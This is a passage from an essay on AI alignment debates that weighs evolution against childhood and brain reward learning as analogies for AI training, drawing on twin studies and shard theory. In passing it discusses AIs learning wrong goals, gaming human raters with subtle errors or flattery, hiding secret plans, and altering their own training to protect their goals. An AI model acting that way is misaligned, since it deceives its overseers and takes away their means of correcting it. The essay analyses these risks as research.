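Pope wrote out the equivalent argument for sudden capability gains, but he also calls the human mismatch "an easily predicted consequence" of evolution's two-level structure. If that structure made the mismatch certain whether or not $G$ is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the mismatch is not evidence for or against $G$. If $G$ would make the mismatch certain but evolution's structure alone gave it a 50% chance, the ratio is 2, and someone who began at even odds on $G$ should move to about 67%.

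Mowshowitz accepts this logic and agrees that if known mechanisms made evolution's outcome inevitable, everyone should discuss the mechanisms instead. But he thinks most people find those mechanisms far from obvious until they look at the result. He also argues that if humans had turned out to pursue fitness consciously, optimists would surely have counted that as good news, so the actual outcome must be at least slightly bad news. Pope replied that such a world was close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how optimization works.

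I think Pope's rule is sound, but he applies it too confidently. Nobody can explain human values as completely as a landmine on a wheel explains an explosion, and shard theory itself needs an extra genetic mechanism to account for Pope's salt-starved rats. The ratio is probably above 1, though his objections are good reasons to put it well below what pessimists assume.

### Have humans really departed from fitness?

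Other critics deny that there was much of a mismatch. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argued in 2023 that evolution selected for particular traits, which kept changing, and never for fitness as such. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths survived better than light ones, and the advantage reversed when the air cleared. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. Sotala thinks the traits that selection favoured in humans have persisted remarkably well, since people still want sex, want children and want to look after them.

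Limiting family size is also an old practice. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. By contrast, only 22% of people in a 2022 survey had no children and wanted none. On this reading, our desires have persisted through enormous changes in circumstances, which is mildly encouraging about AI.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs to make a similar point against Yudkowsky and Soares. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in the homes and fields where they lived, and it is misleading to describe this as optimization for genetic fitness. AIs trained by reinforcement learning likewise pick up behaviour that suits their training scenarios, without acquiring an abstract desire for reward.

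The usual reply to Sotala is that old desires can have new consequences. People have always feared disease, but this fear led them to wipe out smallpox only recently. Sotala answered that an ancient villager who heard the story would have understood it and probably cheered. I think he's right, but the villager's approval shouldn't reassure us, because ancient people correspond to earlier versions of the AI, while the developer corresponds to the process that selected them. A CoinRun agent that keeps moving right also has the same goal as its earlier self, but that helps the developer only if moving right was the intended goal.

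Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) judges humanity by a different standard, the number of copies of human genes. He considers the result a great success, since our species scores more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence regularly turned creatures against reproduction, he says, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that stopped breeding. In his view, Soares criticizes a detail of evolution's design and ignores how well humans have done by this measure.

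A pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, objected that selection favours a gene's share of the next generation rather than large totals. A gene that helps its carriers to reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but lowers everyone's reproduction a little with each copy, will spread through the species even if it eventually drives the species extinct. Most people make little effort to increase their own genes' share. In the pair's later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), TekhneMakre points out that few men are keen to donate sperm, though it would be an easy way to have many children.

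Cannell considers individual failures irrelevant, because in many species most individuals never reproduce. He thinks the population matters instead, because its members' odd goals tend to average out. His optimism therefore depends on there being many AIs. He concedes that the comparison would no longer hold if one AI suddenly took over the world. He imagines a medieval person seizing the world by magic and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. He says this leaves a high probability of doom, though he thinks the scenario is unlikely.

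The two also disagree about the future. TekhneMakre sees the population boom as a temporary side effect of technology that people wanted for other reasons. Cannell calls this circular because it relies on a decline that hasn't happened. He has a point about humanity's evolutionary success so far. But what people do now already shows that they want things other than fitness, whether or not the population declines.

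The dialogue did persuade TekhneMakre of one thing, that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, which has no plans or wishes. TekhneMakre proposed the narrower term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. The evolution analogy requires only this, and Cannell's figures are compatible with it. He does show that the wrong goal can coexist with a very good result for a long time.

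### Does training on long reasoning bring back the two levels?

Developers now train many language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Typically, the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the final answer is correct. One reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether this kind of training should revive the evolution analogy.

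Pope had written that a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's sharp left turn would have to create an inner learner whose own objective didn't include human values, give it around a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. The reader thought that very long reasoning on hard problems nearly met these conditions. In this reader's analogy, a chain of reasoning corresponded to a lifetime, and the correct answer corresponded to surviving offspring.

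Another reader answered that two differences remain. An organism's experiences barely change the genes it passes on, whereas developers can train a model on what its reasoning contains as well as on whether it succeeded. A model also brings to each problem what it learned from human text, including a picture of human values.

The difference in scale also supports this reply. Pope's figure of 1.2 billion brain updates is 24,000 times the number of tokens in a 50,000-token chain of reasoning, and the model's weights stay fixed while it writes. When the model's final answer scores well, standard training methods also make every step of its reasoning more likely, so training directly shapes what happens within the "lifetime", which natural selection could not do.

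But developers may prefer not to use the first of the two differences. The reader who raised it also thought that training on the content of reasoning was a bad idea, for reasons unrelated to evolution. He or she expected developers to move away from reasoning in readable language, because words aren't the best medium for every problem. A developer who rewards only final answers, and can't follow how the model reached them, gives up part of the advantage over evolution that Pope's fourth objection describes, so the two levels partly return at the point where supervision matters.

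### Possibility, and a little more

After criticism of his essay, Sotala separated two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that an AI trained towards a goal in one setting may not keep to it when the setting changes enough. The strong claim is that human history gives good reason to expect a departure so large that the original goal becomes unrecognizable. He accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one, and Pope's objections support him. Evolution had no direct access to values and no way to correct a child, and none of our ancestors had heard of the goal. The size of its failure is therefore a poor guide to how badly a process without those three limitations would fail.

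The evolution analogy still supports more than the bare possibility of misalignment. It suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out what its developers had trained it for without adopting that as its goal. Humans have worked out what selection favours, and hardly anyone responded by trying to maximize it. Pope can fairly reply that people learned about fitness too late for it to shape their values, while an AI may know about its intended goal from early in training. That is a reason for developers to instil the right goal early, but not a reason to expect that greater intelligence will later correct a wrong one.

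We can't use evolution to estimate how likely a given AI is to acquire a wrong goal. That depends on how often gradient descent settles on a proxy when the system could have learned the intended goal and developers are watching for mistakes. The analogy deserves more weight when developers reward only results and can't see how the system achieves them, and less when they can catch a bad habit as it forms.

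## Applying the same objections to the brain's reward learning

In the comments under *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope debated the ice cream example with a reader, Vaniver. He asked why anyone would try to learn from evolution's failures, and gave five reasons not to. Evolution, he argued, was much less intelligent than human designers and had far poorer tools for shaping minds. It worked on two levels, by selecting reward circuitry. It made up for these limits with millions of generations of tiny changes, which developers can't run. Finally, alignment researchers want to understand how a trained system behaves in a new situation, and the human case wasn't an example of that.

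Vaniver replied that all five items on Pope's list seem to fit the training of language models, and human learning too. If they do fit human learning, the list counts against the comparison Pope recommends. Vaniver said this fit was less obvious and might hold only for parts of human learning. The one example Vaniver gave was that whatever prunes a person's unused nerves seems much less intelligent than the person. The table covers the whole list.

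| Pope's criticism of evolution | Evolution | A person's learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent than human designers | Yes | Partly: brain cells follow simple rules, but parents and teachers can think | Disputed: the updates are mindless, but people choose the data and rewards |
| Poor tools for shaping minds | Yes: it could change only genes | Mixed: the brain changes its own connections, but parents work from outside | Mostly no, and Vaniver largely agrees |
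| Two levels | Yes | The lifetime is the inner level, with reward circuitry from the outer one | Disputed: Vaniver counts training as the outer level and reading a prompt as the inner one |
| Used resources developers lack | Yes: millions of generations | Partly: one lifetime, but with circuitry that took those generations to evolve | Disputed: Vaniver says gradient descent also makes vast numbers of tiny changes |
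| Not a case of one trained system in a new situation | Yes, on Pope's account | No: the same person can meet a new situation | Disputed: Vaniver reads the criticism differently |

A child inherits reward circuitry and learns to predict the world during its lifetime. In Vaniver's two-level picture of AI, a language model instead learns to predict during the long training that stands in for its evolutionary history, which Vaniver notes is odd. Its knowledge of the world therefore gets mixed up with whatever shapes its goals, and Vaniver expects this to make alignment harder.

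Pope and Vaniver are talking about different things in the last row. Pope means that ancestral and modern humans are separately trained systems. Vaniver means that developers train models to predict text when they want conversation and answers, so the objective is a stand-in from the start. Vaniver's worry about AI training is fair, but it doesn't make evolution an example of a single trained system meeting a new situation.

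The force of a criticism also depends on whether the example succeeded or failed. A handicap makes a failure less informative and a success more informative, while a hidden advantage does the reverse. Suppose a cook with a blunt knife and a faulty oven ruins a dinner. A cook with good equipment learns little from this. But if the dinner is excellent, the well-equipped cook has reason for confidence, unless the first cook used a sauce that somebody else had spent a week preparing.

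Pessimists cite evolution as a failure, so its low intelligence and poor tools count against their argument. Optimists cite childhood as a success, so they can accept that parents have poor tools, and Pope and Belrose build their case on this point. An optimist can therefore consistently raise these two criticisms against evolution but not against childhood. The fourth criticism is the one that threatens the optimists' argument, because a child is born with a brain that evolution has already prepared for learning.

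Pope accepts that reward circuitry affects what a learner comes to value. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) gave evolution less than a tenth of the weight it gave human learning. A reader asked whether a snake with human intelligence, raised in human society, would therefore be 96% aligned with humanity. Pope answered that his weights measured evidence about AI, not the sources of human values. He wrote that the snake would lack human-like reward circuitry and would probably learn to value very different things than a person would from the same experiences.

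### How a brain learns from reward

The standard account of reward learning starts from surprise. The brain keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect in each situation, and changes the estimate when events turn out better or worse than expected. In simplified textbook notation,

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for the present situation, $s'$ is the next situation, $r$ is any reward that arrives in between, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The surprise, $\delta$, is the reward prediction error.

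Suppose a toddler hears the fridge door and then gets juice worth 1 unit of reward, with $\alpha$ at 0.1. The first time, the toddler expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the estimate for the sound of the door rises to 0.1. The second time, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19. After twenty times, the estimate is about 0.88 and the juice is hardly a surprise. The pleasant surprise now comes with the sound of the door, because the toddler can't predict when it will happen. If the fridge is empty, the error is −0.88. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work reports that the activity of some of the brain's dopamine neurons closely matches such errors.

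The estimate also guides choices. When the toddler thinks of going to the fridge, a high estimate makes the idea attractive before any juice arrives. The reward comes too late to influence that choice and can only correct the estimate for next time.

The equation takes $r$ as given, but a developer who hopes to copy human success needs to know where $r$ comes from. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world, much like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces the rewards and other training signals, and it has its own senses. For example, its superior colliculus can respond to faces and sudden movement before the rest of the brain has learned to recognize a face.

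Evolution couldn't use survival or reproduction as the reward, since an animal can't learn from its own death. The steering subsystem instead rewards many intermediate things, such as warmth, play, exploration and company. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, but no inborn circuit can contain the concept of a scientist, so it is a puzzle how the circuit for shame gets triggered at the right time.

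Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is his best-developed example:

1. An inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when there are slight signs of danger but the baby is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo.
2. An assessor receives signals from many parts of the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laugh.
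3. The assessor keeps the connections that help it predict and weakens the others.
4. As the child's understanding grows, the assessor comes to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as an awkward remark at dinner. The old circuit then produces a laugh at something it could never have recognized.

Some of this has good support. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, and a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note comes closer to an older tutor's song or moves away from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs without correcting itself. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.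 These findings show that reward in animals can be varied, specialized and sensitive to social context, but not that Thought Assessors exist in the form Byrnes describes. Asterisk's essay says the theory's details are far from validated.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion and similar feelings would fit into a few hundred lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). He agrees with Pope and Belrose that this is simple compared with a large trained network, but doesn't see how it helps, since nobody knows what the lines are. Sotala suggested an answer in the comments: if the drives are simple, researchers who can experiment freely on AIs may not need long to reproduce them. That is a reasonable hope, but until researchers succeed, AIs will lack the circuitry that people have, and developers will need some other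 source of decency. Their main candidates are human text and human ratings.

### What was the brain supposed to learn?

Childhood counts as a success only if it hit some target. Joachim Bartosik, a reader of Pope's 2022 essay, asked what that target was. He pointed out that if human values are by definition whatever people learn from their surroundings, we learn nothing from finding that people have them.

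Reward is one possible target, since it is the closest thing the brain has to a training objective. Pope acknowledges that people are misaligned with their reward circuitry. In his example, someone can press a button that would maximize their reward but kill a beloved family member. Most people wouldn't press it, because they bring values from their earlier life into the new situation and act on them even when that means less reward. Human learning therefore supports the basic conclusion of the evolution analogy, that training a capable agent on one thing can produce an agent that wants another. Most of us are glad that people fail in this way, but a developer who had put all their effort into designing the perfect reward might not be.

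Belrose offered Bartosik a different target: the things that helped our ancestors to reproduce, such as cooperation, sex, fear of death and a taste for sugar. She thought people were "pretty well aligned" by that standard. Wei Dai, another commenter, was gloomier, because evolution seemed to have succeeded only with easier goals that it could instil, and it had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one bad attempt would ruin everything. Belrose replied that food, love and revenge give a learner frequent feedback within its lifetime, which reproductive success doesn't. She said that agents built by evolution should expect to have easily learned values, and concluded, "So evolution suggests alignment should be easy."

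This is surprising from Belrose, because her own essay with Pope rejects evolution as a guide to alignment. If evolution's results are too remote from AI training to support pessimism, they can't straightforwardly support optimism either. She has a partial defence, because evolution's poor tools make any success it had more impressive. But Wei Dai had already pointed out that evolution had the hidden advantage of an enormous number of attempts, and Belrose didn't explain why this shouldn't reduce the value of the example. This exchange comes closer to a clear double standard than any other discussed here.

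Wei Dai also asked about people who care about things that give no feedback, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wants humanity not to waste its long-term potential. Belrose attributed such goals to thousands of years of cultural development. She thought developers could instil them more easily by training AIs to imitate the human thinking that leads to them. That may well be true, but her answer relies on copying finished human thought and no longer supports the claim that simple rewards will be enough.

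### Where brains and language models differ

Byrnes listed differences between brains and language models to show that reassuring evidence from language models wouldn't apply to advanced AI, which he expects to work more like a brain than today's systems do. He didn't offer the differences as proof that alignment is easy or hard. But optimists who draw conclusions about language models from children have to account for the same differences.

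Byrnes lists imitation first. After its initial training, a language model outputs the text it predicts, so it imitates people by predicting them. A child who watches someone wave predicts sights and sounds, but has to send commands to its own muscles to wave back, and the predictions don't translate simply into those commands. Byrnes concludes that people imitate others because past rewards have made them want to, while the model does it mechanically.

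Belrose replied that she didn't see why any of the differences he listed mattered for safety. Davis's pessimist gives almost the same answer when an optimist points out that natural selection isn't gradient descent. Both answers dismiss the differences too quickly. A model that can pick up considerate behaviour from text, without being rewarded for it, has an advantage that no child has. This is good news about language models, but it makes childhood less relevant to them, because the model's good behaviour would have a different cause from the child's.

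Byrnes also thinks that brains keep expectation separate from desire, so a person can expect rain and want sunshine. In a language model, he says, expecting the next token to be "a" is the same as wanting it to be "a", or if there is a difference, it is complicated and nobody wrote it into the code. Belrose denied that brains separate the two cleanly, since people mix up their beliefs and desires all the time. Sotala gave an example from police psychology. Officers under extreme stress sometimes shoot a suspect who has already surrendered, because they have fixed on the possibility that they will have to shoot. They seem to act out a prediction of something they don't want. Byrnes answered that finding one similar component in two systems doesn't help much, because safety depends on the whole algorithm. Sotala's example does show that Byrnes's distinction has exceptions, but people can still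 expect something and act to prevent it, as a driver does by braking when he expects a crash.

The third difference is that a brain changes while it thinks, whereas a language model's weights stay the same while it reasons. If a scientist solves a problem just by thinking about it for ten minutes, what they work out in the first five minutes alters connections in their brain, and the next five minutes depend on those changes. Byrnes argued that developers couldn't fully trust their earlier safety tests of a brain-like AI, because even reading the morning newspaper would change it slightly.

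Belrose replied that developers can let the AI learn in several environments and test it again afterwards, and that they can also interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state. She conceded that continuous learning is less stable, but said that instability harms abilities as well as alignment, so a pessimist would need to explain why alignment should suffer more without anyone noticing. Sotala added that a psychologist who had studied him closely for a year wouldn't have to start again just because he had read a newspaper. Byrnes accepted this about newspapers, but said the better comparison was whether a person's values can change over several years in a new job, which they plainly can. Pope treats the difference as one of degree, since researchers have already built AIs that keep learning while they run.

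This dispute affects one of the optimists' favourite arguments, Pope and Belrose's claim that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would turn the circuits involved to something more useful. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He guesses that the brain edits desires mainly through reward prediction errors, a much cruder method than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain to erase every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. If Byrnes is right, the optimists' argument depends on AI training being unlike the brain in this respect. Their claim that gradient descent is safer than the brain's learning then weakens their claim that the two are similar enough for one to predict the other, and vice versa.

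Finally, Pope and Belrose compare the developers who reward an AI to the brain's innate reward system. Byrnes points out that human ratings capture adult preferences, which are the product of innate drives and decades of experience. For example, the innate drive behind laughter involves hormones and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, but a rater who rewards a model for a good joke is passing on an adult sense of humour. Belrose's explanation of the comparison, that developers update the AI's circuitry directly, doesn't address this point.

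Byrnes's distinction matters because the two kinds of signal can go wrong in different ways. Innate drives produce decent adults only if the learner and its surroundings are suitable. Ratings describe what adults like much more directly, but they reward whatever looks good to the rater. Marks worries that this will teach AIs to insert subtle errors that win undeserved scores. A child's hypothalamus can also be tricked, for example by sweets, but flattery and faked evidence work better on a human rater.

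### Why most people don't take heroin

Many people become addicts, which casts doubt on the claim that learning from reward gives people good and stable values. Marks compared addicts with an AI that values its raters' thumbs-up button, and explained how training could produce such an AI. If the button press and the rater's happiness always went together in training, nothing in the data would show which of the two the model should value, and the two might be equally simple for a model that understood both. The problem could also appear suddenly as models improve, because a model can't value the button until it has learned that the button exists.

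Shard theory's answer starts with people who never try heroin, although they know it would be intensely rewarding. Past rewards shaped what they value, which might include their children, their work or a dog, and they judge the idea of taking heroin by those values. Heroin's reward has not yet happened, so it has not strengthened any tendency to take it. In the notation above, the estimate $V$ for taking heroin stays low until the first dose produces a huge $\delta$. These people also have a reason to avoid the first dose, because they can foresee that addiction would make them neglect what they now love.

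This answer also accounts for addicts, because after a few doses the drug has built a strong shard of its own. It implies that the order of events is crucial. A person who already has other values and understands what the drug does when they first encounter it has some protection that a small child lacks.

De Font Reaulx offers a rival explanation in slides from 2026. In this view, reward is evidence about value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance, and the mind tries to estimate the value itself. Artificially produced reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. If shard theory is right, developers should instil good values before the AI can tamper with its reward. They also need an AI that treats reward as evidence about value if de Font Reaulx is right, and it isn't obvious that ordinary training produces one.

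Even if shard theory is right, the drug example is reassuring only when the person's values were good to begin with. Some people with a drinking problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, so that their future rewards match what they already want. Most of us admire this. An AI that did the equivalent would alter its own training to protect its current goals. If those goals were wrong, its developers would lose their means of correcting them.

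Pope's best argument against using evolution as a guide also applies to the brain's reward learning. He says that evolution could not have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But babies have no concept of reward circuitry either. A baby who reaches for juice is thinking, if anything, about juice, so the brain strengthens thoughts about juice. By the time people learn what dopamine is, they have cared about other things for years. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about reinforcement learning and human raters before developers reward it for anything. The thought "this answer will score well" can therefore come before a reward, and training can then strengthen it.

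Pope's rule is that we can't generalize from one case to another when the outcome in the first is explained by a feature the second lacks. People may learn to love things other than reward partly because they don't know about reward. If so, by his own rule Pope should give less weight to the human example too. A language model does know far more than a baby about what people value, which favors the optimist. Still, an optimist who discounts evolution because humans had no concept of what it was selecting for must apply the same objection to babies, who have no concept of reward.

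Marks's guess about cooperation can be tested the same way. If people learn to value cooperation because they live among equals, then equality helps cause that value, and its absence in AI training would be a relevant difference. Optimists who think people are decent because of their environment need to say which features of that environment matter and how AI training will supply them.

### How much does a similar mechanism prove?

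Pope's main positive reason for preferring human learning is that brains and AIs learn in similar ways, through many small updates that mostly serve prediction. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he adds that AI researchers were looking for whatever worked well on language, not trying to copy the brain, and he thinks they arrived at a similar design because few designs work. His 2022 essay points out that the genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a modern network, and that this number strongly affects how a system learns.

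This likeness is useful on some questions. Yudkowsky guessed that a system trained to predict people might come to want things that are especially easy to predict. Pope replied that the human brain is trained intensively to predict what its eyes will see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the job easier. He later admitted that he had overstated this, since people can learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings if bad things tend to happen there. The example is still decent evidence that training a network to predict doesn't automatically make it value prediction. The brain is relevant here because it shares with AI systems the feature in dispute, training by prediction, and evolution offers no comparable evidence.

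Questions about decency are different. The CoinRun agent also learned through many small updates to a network, and it ran straight past the coin. If the same broad mechanism can produce a kind adult, a heroin addict and an agent that only runs to the right, the mechanism alone can't explain why the adult is kind. Much of the explanation must lie in the rewards, the experiences and their order, and a language model's training is very different from a childhood in all three.

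The part of the brain chosen for comparison also matters. When Vaniver suggested that people's more abstract thinking can develop self-serving patterns, Pope replied that the visual cortex was a better guide to the danger in language models, because its training is more like theirs. He said the parts involved in making decisions have more influence over what they learn from next and can fall into self-reinforcing loops. This distinction is sensible, but kindness and loyalty presumably depend on the decision-making parts too, so an optimist who dismisses those parts as evidence of danger can't also cite them for reassurance.

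Pope's billions of human examples also vary less than one might expect from a sample that large. Children differ in genes and upbringing, but nearly all of them have the same basic reward circuitry and grow up among people. Each child is a new training run with almost the same setup, whereas AI developers keep changing theirs. Pope's objection about separate training runs therefore applies when optimists use evidence from children in general to draw conclusions about an AI that nobody has trained yet, but not when they predict how one person will behave in a new situation.

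A later commenter on the 2022 essay, wolajacy, objected that humans differ little in ability compared with the distance between an ant and a person, and that a lifetime of learning doesn't take anyone outside the human range. Pope's example of a dog lover who gains enormous power and still wants dogs to exist is plausible, but nobody has observed a person go through such a change. The objection doesn't apply to evolution, which produced minds at very different levels of ability, although it did so in separate species and not by making one mind steadily more capable.

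Optimists have good reason to consult the brain before evolution when they want to know how a learner's values relate to what earned it reward, because the brain's learning acts directly on the network that holds those values, while evolution's did not. This doesn't justify predicting that AIs will turn out as decent as most people, because people start with reward circuitry that took evolution millions of generations to produce. How much this difference weakens the prediction depends on how much of people's decency is inherited and how much comes from upbringing, which twin studies can help to separate.

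## What parenting and childhood show

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes gives two explanations for why most children grow into reasonably sociable adults. One is that evolved drives make people want to fit in, help others and copy those they admire. The other is that parents and society gradually shape children through rewards, punishments and control over their experiences. He thinks Pope and Belrose conflate the two. They credit adults with "shaping young humans into kind and productive adults", but also say that parents tailor rewards and punishments to the child's innate drives.

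Byrnes leans towards evolved drives as the explanation for children's kindness. To him, saying that parents make children kind sounds almost as absurd as saying that parents give them four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of parents should not reassure developers much, because their AIs have no such drives. But if parents are mostly responsible, then simple teaching methods can instil decent values, which is more encouraging for developers because they have teaching methods too.

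### Twins and adopted children

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home. If identical twins are much more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes probably explain much of the variation in it. If fraternal twins are almost as alike as identical ones, the home probably matters more. The usual formulas are

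$$A = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad C = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad E = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

Here $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins, and $r_{DZ}$ is the correlation between fraternal twins. $A$ is heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. $C$ is the share that comes from the shared environment, which is whatever makes children in the same home more alike. $E$ is the share that comes from everything else, including luck, separate friends and measurement error.

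*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined virtually all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits. The average correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, so the formulas give a heritability of 0.60 and a shared environment of only 0.04. The studies' own estimates averaged 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for shared environment. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to how researchers choose their statistical models. When the formula gives a negative number for shared environment, researchers tend to switch to a model without it. The negative number then enters the average as zero, which pushes the average up.

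Those averages include blood pressure and the shape of the eyeball. Applying the formulas to the traits closest to values gives a more mixed picture:

| Traits | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes ($A$) | Shared environment ($C$) | Everything else ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
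| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Social interactions | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Byrnes's view fits personality well but not social values, for which the home seems to matter about twice as much as genes. These figures are imprecise because the correlation for fraternal twins comes from only 45 traits. Still, the studies' own estimates of the shared environment's effect on social values were also high, averaging 0.27.

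Byrnes discusses such exceptions in *Heritability*, his guide to this research. Children often keep the religion and political party they grew up with, but their home has much less influence on whether they end up liberal or conservative. He says a family can set defaults, such as which group a child belongs to, and the child's temperament then influences what sort of member he or she becomes.

Kindness looks more like personality. Ando and Kawamoto (2021), in *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*, asked 461 pairs of adult Japanese twins about their altruism towards relatives, friends and strangers. Genes explained 51% of the variation in a general tendency to altruism, and the shared environment explained none. The twins were reporting their own behaviour, and a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect of the home. But the result matches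 research on how securely adults attach to other people, a trait psychologists have often attributed to responsive parenting. According to *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, the largest genetic study of adult attachment found no role for the shared environment.

*An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage* attributes about 50% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes and about 20% to the shared environment, which includes the home. The shared environment's share is larger than for other behavioural traits. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of early conduct problems, reports that aggression is more heritable than rule breaking, and that antisocial behaviour is more heritable in young people who are callous and unemotional. Perhaps upbringing influences whether people keep rules more than whether they care about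 others, though a lower heritability can reflect friends and luck as well as parents.

Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly, because adopted children get them from different people. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a systematic review, describes several studies of one group of adoptive families. In samples of up to 361 families, researchers found no correlation between birth parents' antisocial behaviour and their children's behaviour problems. In a sample of 561, they found that antisocial birth parents tended to have more callous children. An effect that appears only in the larger sample is probably small, so these studies give little support to the idea that children simply inherit a good or bad character.

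Parents do influence children who still live with them. *Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy* (Austerberry, Mateen and colleagues, 2022) combined 139 twin studies and found moderate to high effects of the shared environment on a range of traits. *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* followed adopted children and children living with their biological parents. Children who had warmer parents at age seven were more helpful and cooperative at eleven.

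In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that such effects mostly fade because people never stop learning. A boy may learn to be docile around strict parents, but once he leaves home he tries other ways of living and settles into those his own reward circuitry favours. A few effects do last, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

If Byrnes is right, good behaviour from training is more likely to last in a model with fixed weights than in an AI that keeps learning after deployment. Developers of an AI that keeps learning would need to know what it finds rewarding once they stop supplying the rewards.

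### What twin studies can't measure

Heritability concerns differences between people, so it can be low even for traits that genes plainly cause. Byrnes gives the example of arms, which genes build. The number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are due to accidents. In the same way, a social drive that everyone had in equal strength would add nothing to the heritability of kindness. An experience that every child had would also add nothing to the estimated effect of the shared environment.

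This limits what twin studies can contribute to the dispute. They suggest that swapping one ordinary home for another changes adult personality very little, but they can't show how much of ordinary decency comes from drives that nearly everyone has and how much from care that nearly every child receives. Byrnes's comparison with the heart therefore goes beyond the twin evidence, although that evidence does count against some parents' belief that their particular methods made their children kind.

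Culture is hard to detect for the same reason. A study of twins in Japan would find that the home has almost no effect on which language people speak, because nearly all families there speak Japanese. About a third of the studies that Polderman and colleagues collected used American twins, and only 0.2% used African ones. *Worldwide Well-Being* used simulated twins to estimate the effect of including differences between countries. The shared environment then explained 16% to 23% of the variation in well-being, whereas studies within single countries had found practically no effect. Values such as kindness could easily follow the same pattern, although they are different from well-being. American opinion on gay marriage reversed within a few decades, far too quickly for genetic change to explain it.

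Ordinary twin studies also include few children who grew up without a family. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned infants and toddlers in Romanian institutions to foster families or continued institutional care, so inherited differences can't explain why the two groups turned out differently. On average, the fostered children did better on intelligence tests and formed more secure attachments, and moving earlier generally helped more. By early adolescence, the fostered boys were also less callous than the boys in the other group. Byrnes accepts that extreme neglect is an exception to his view.

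Seth Herd, commenting on Byrnes's essay, points to sociopaths who had a normal upbringing as compelling evidence that innate social drives help to cause decency. Together with the Romanian children, they suggest that neither innate drives nor ordinary care is always enough without the other. Herd adds that the drives evolved to work within normal human experience, so he doubts that they would produce a well-behaved AI under very different training, even if developers managed to copy them.

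### The detached lever

Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2008, in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title refers to a television episode he had heard about secondhand, in which a captain boards an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. He removes a lever from its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, a lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to raise a kind AI by giving it loving but occasionally strict parents. He argues that loving treatment works on a child only because of machinery that natural selection took millions of years to build.

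Yudkowsky supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs a more complicated design than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. Someone who sees the fur grow when the weather turns cold may think the cold alone caused it. Likewise, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly must already have some way of turning kind treatment into kindness. He concludes that programmers would find it easier to make an AI that is unconditionally nice than one that becomes nice if its parents are.

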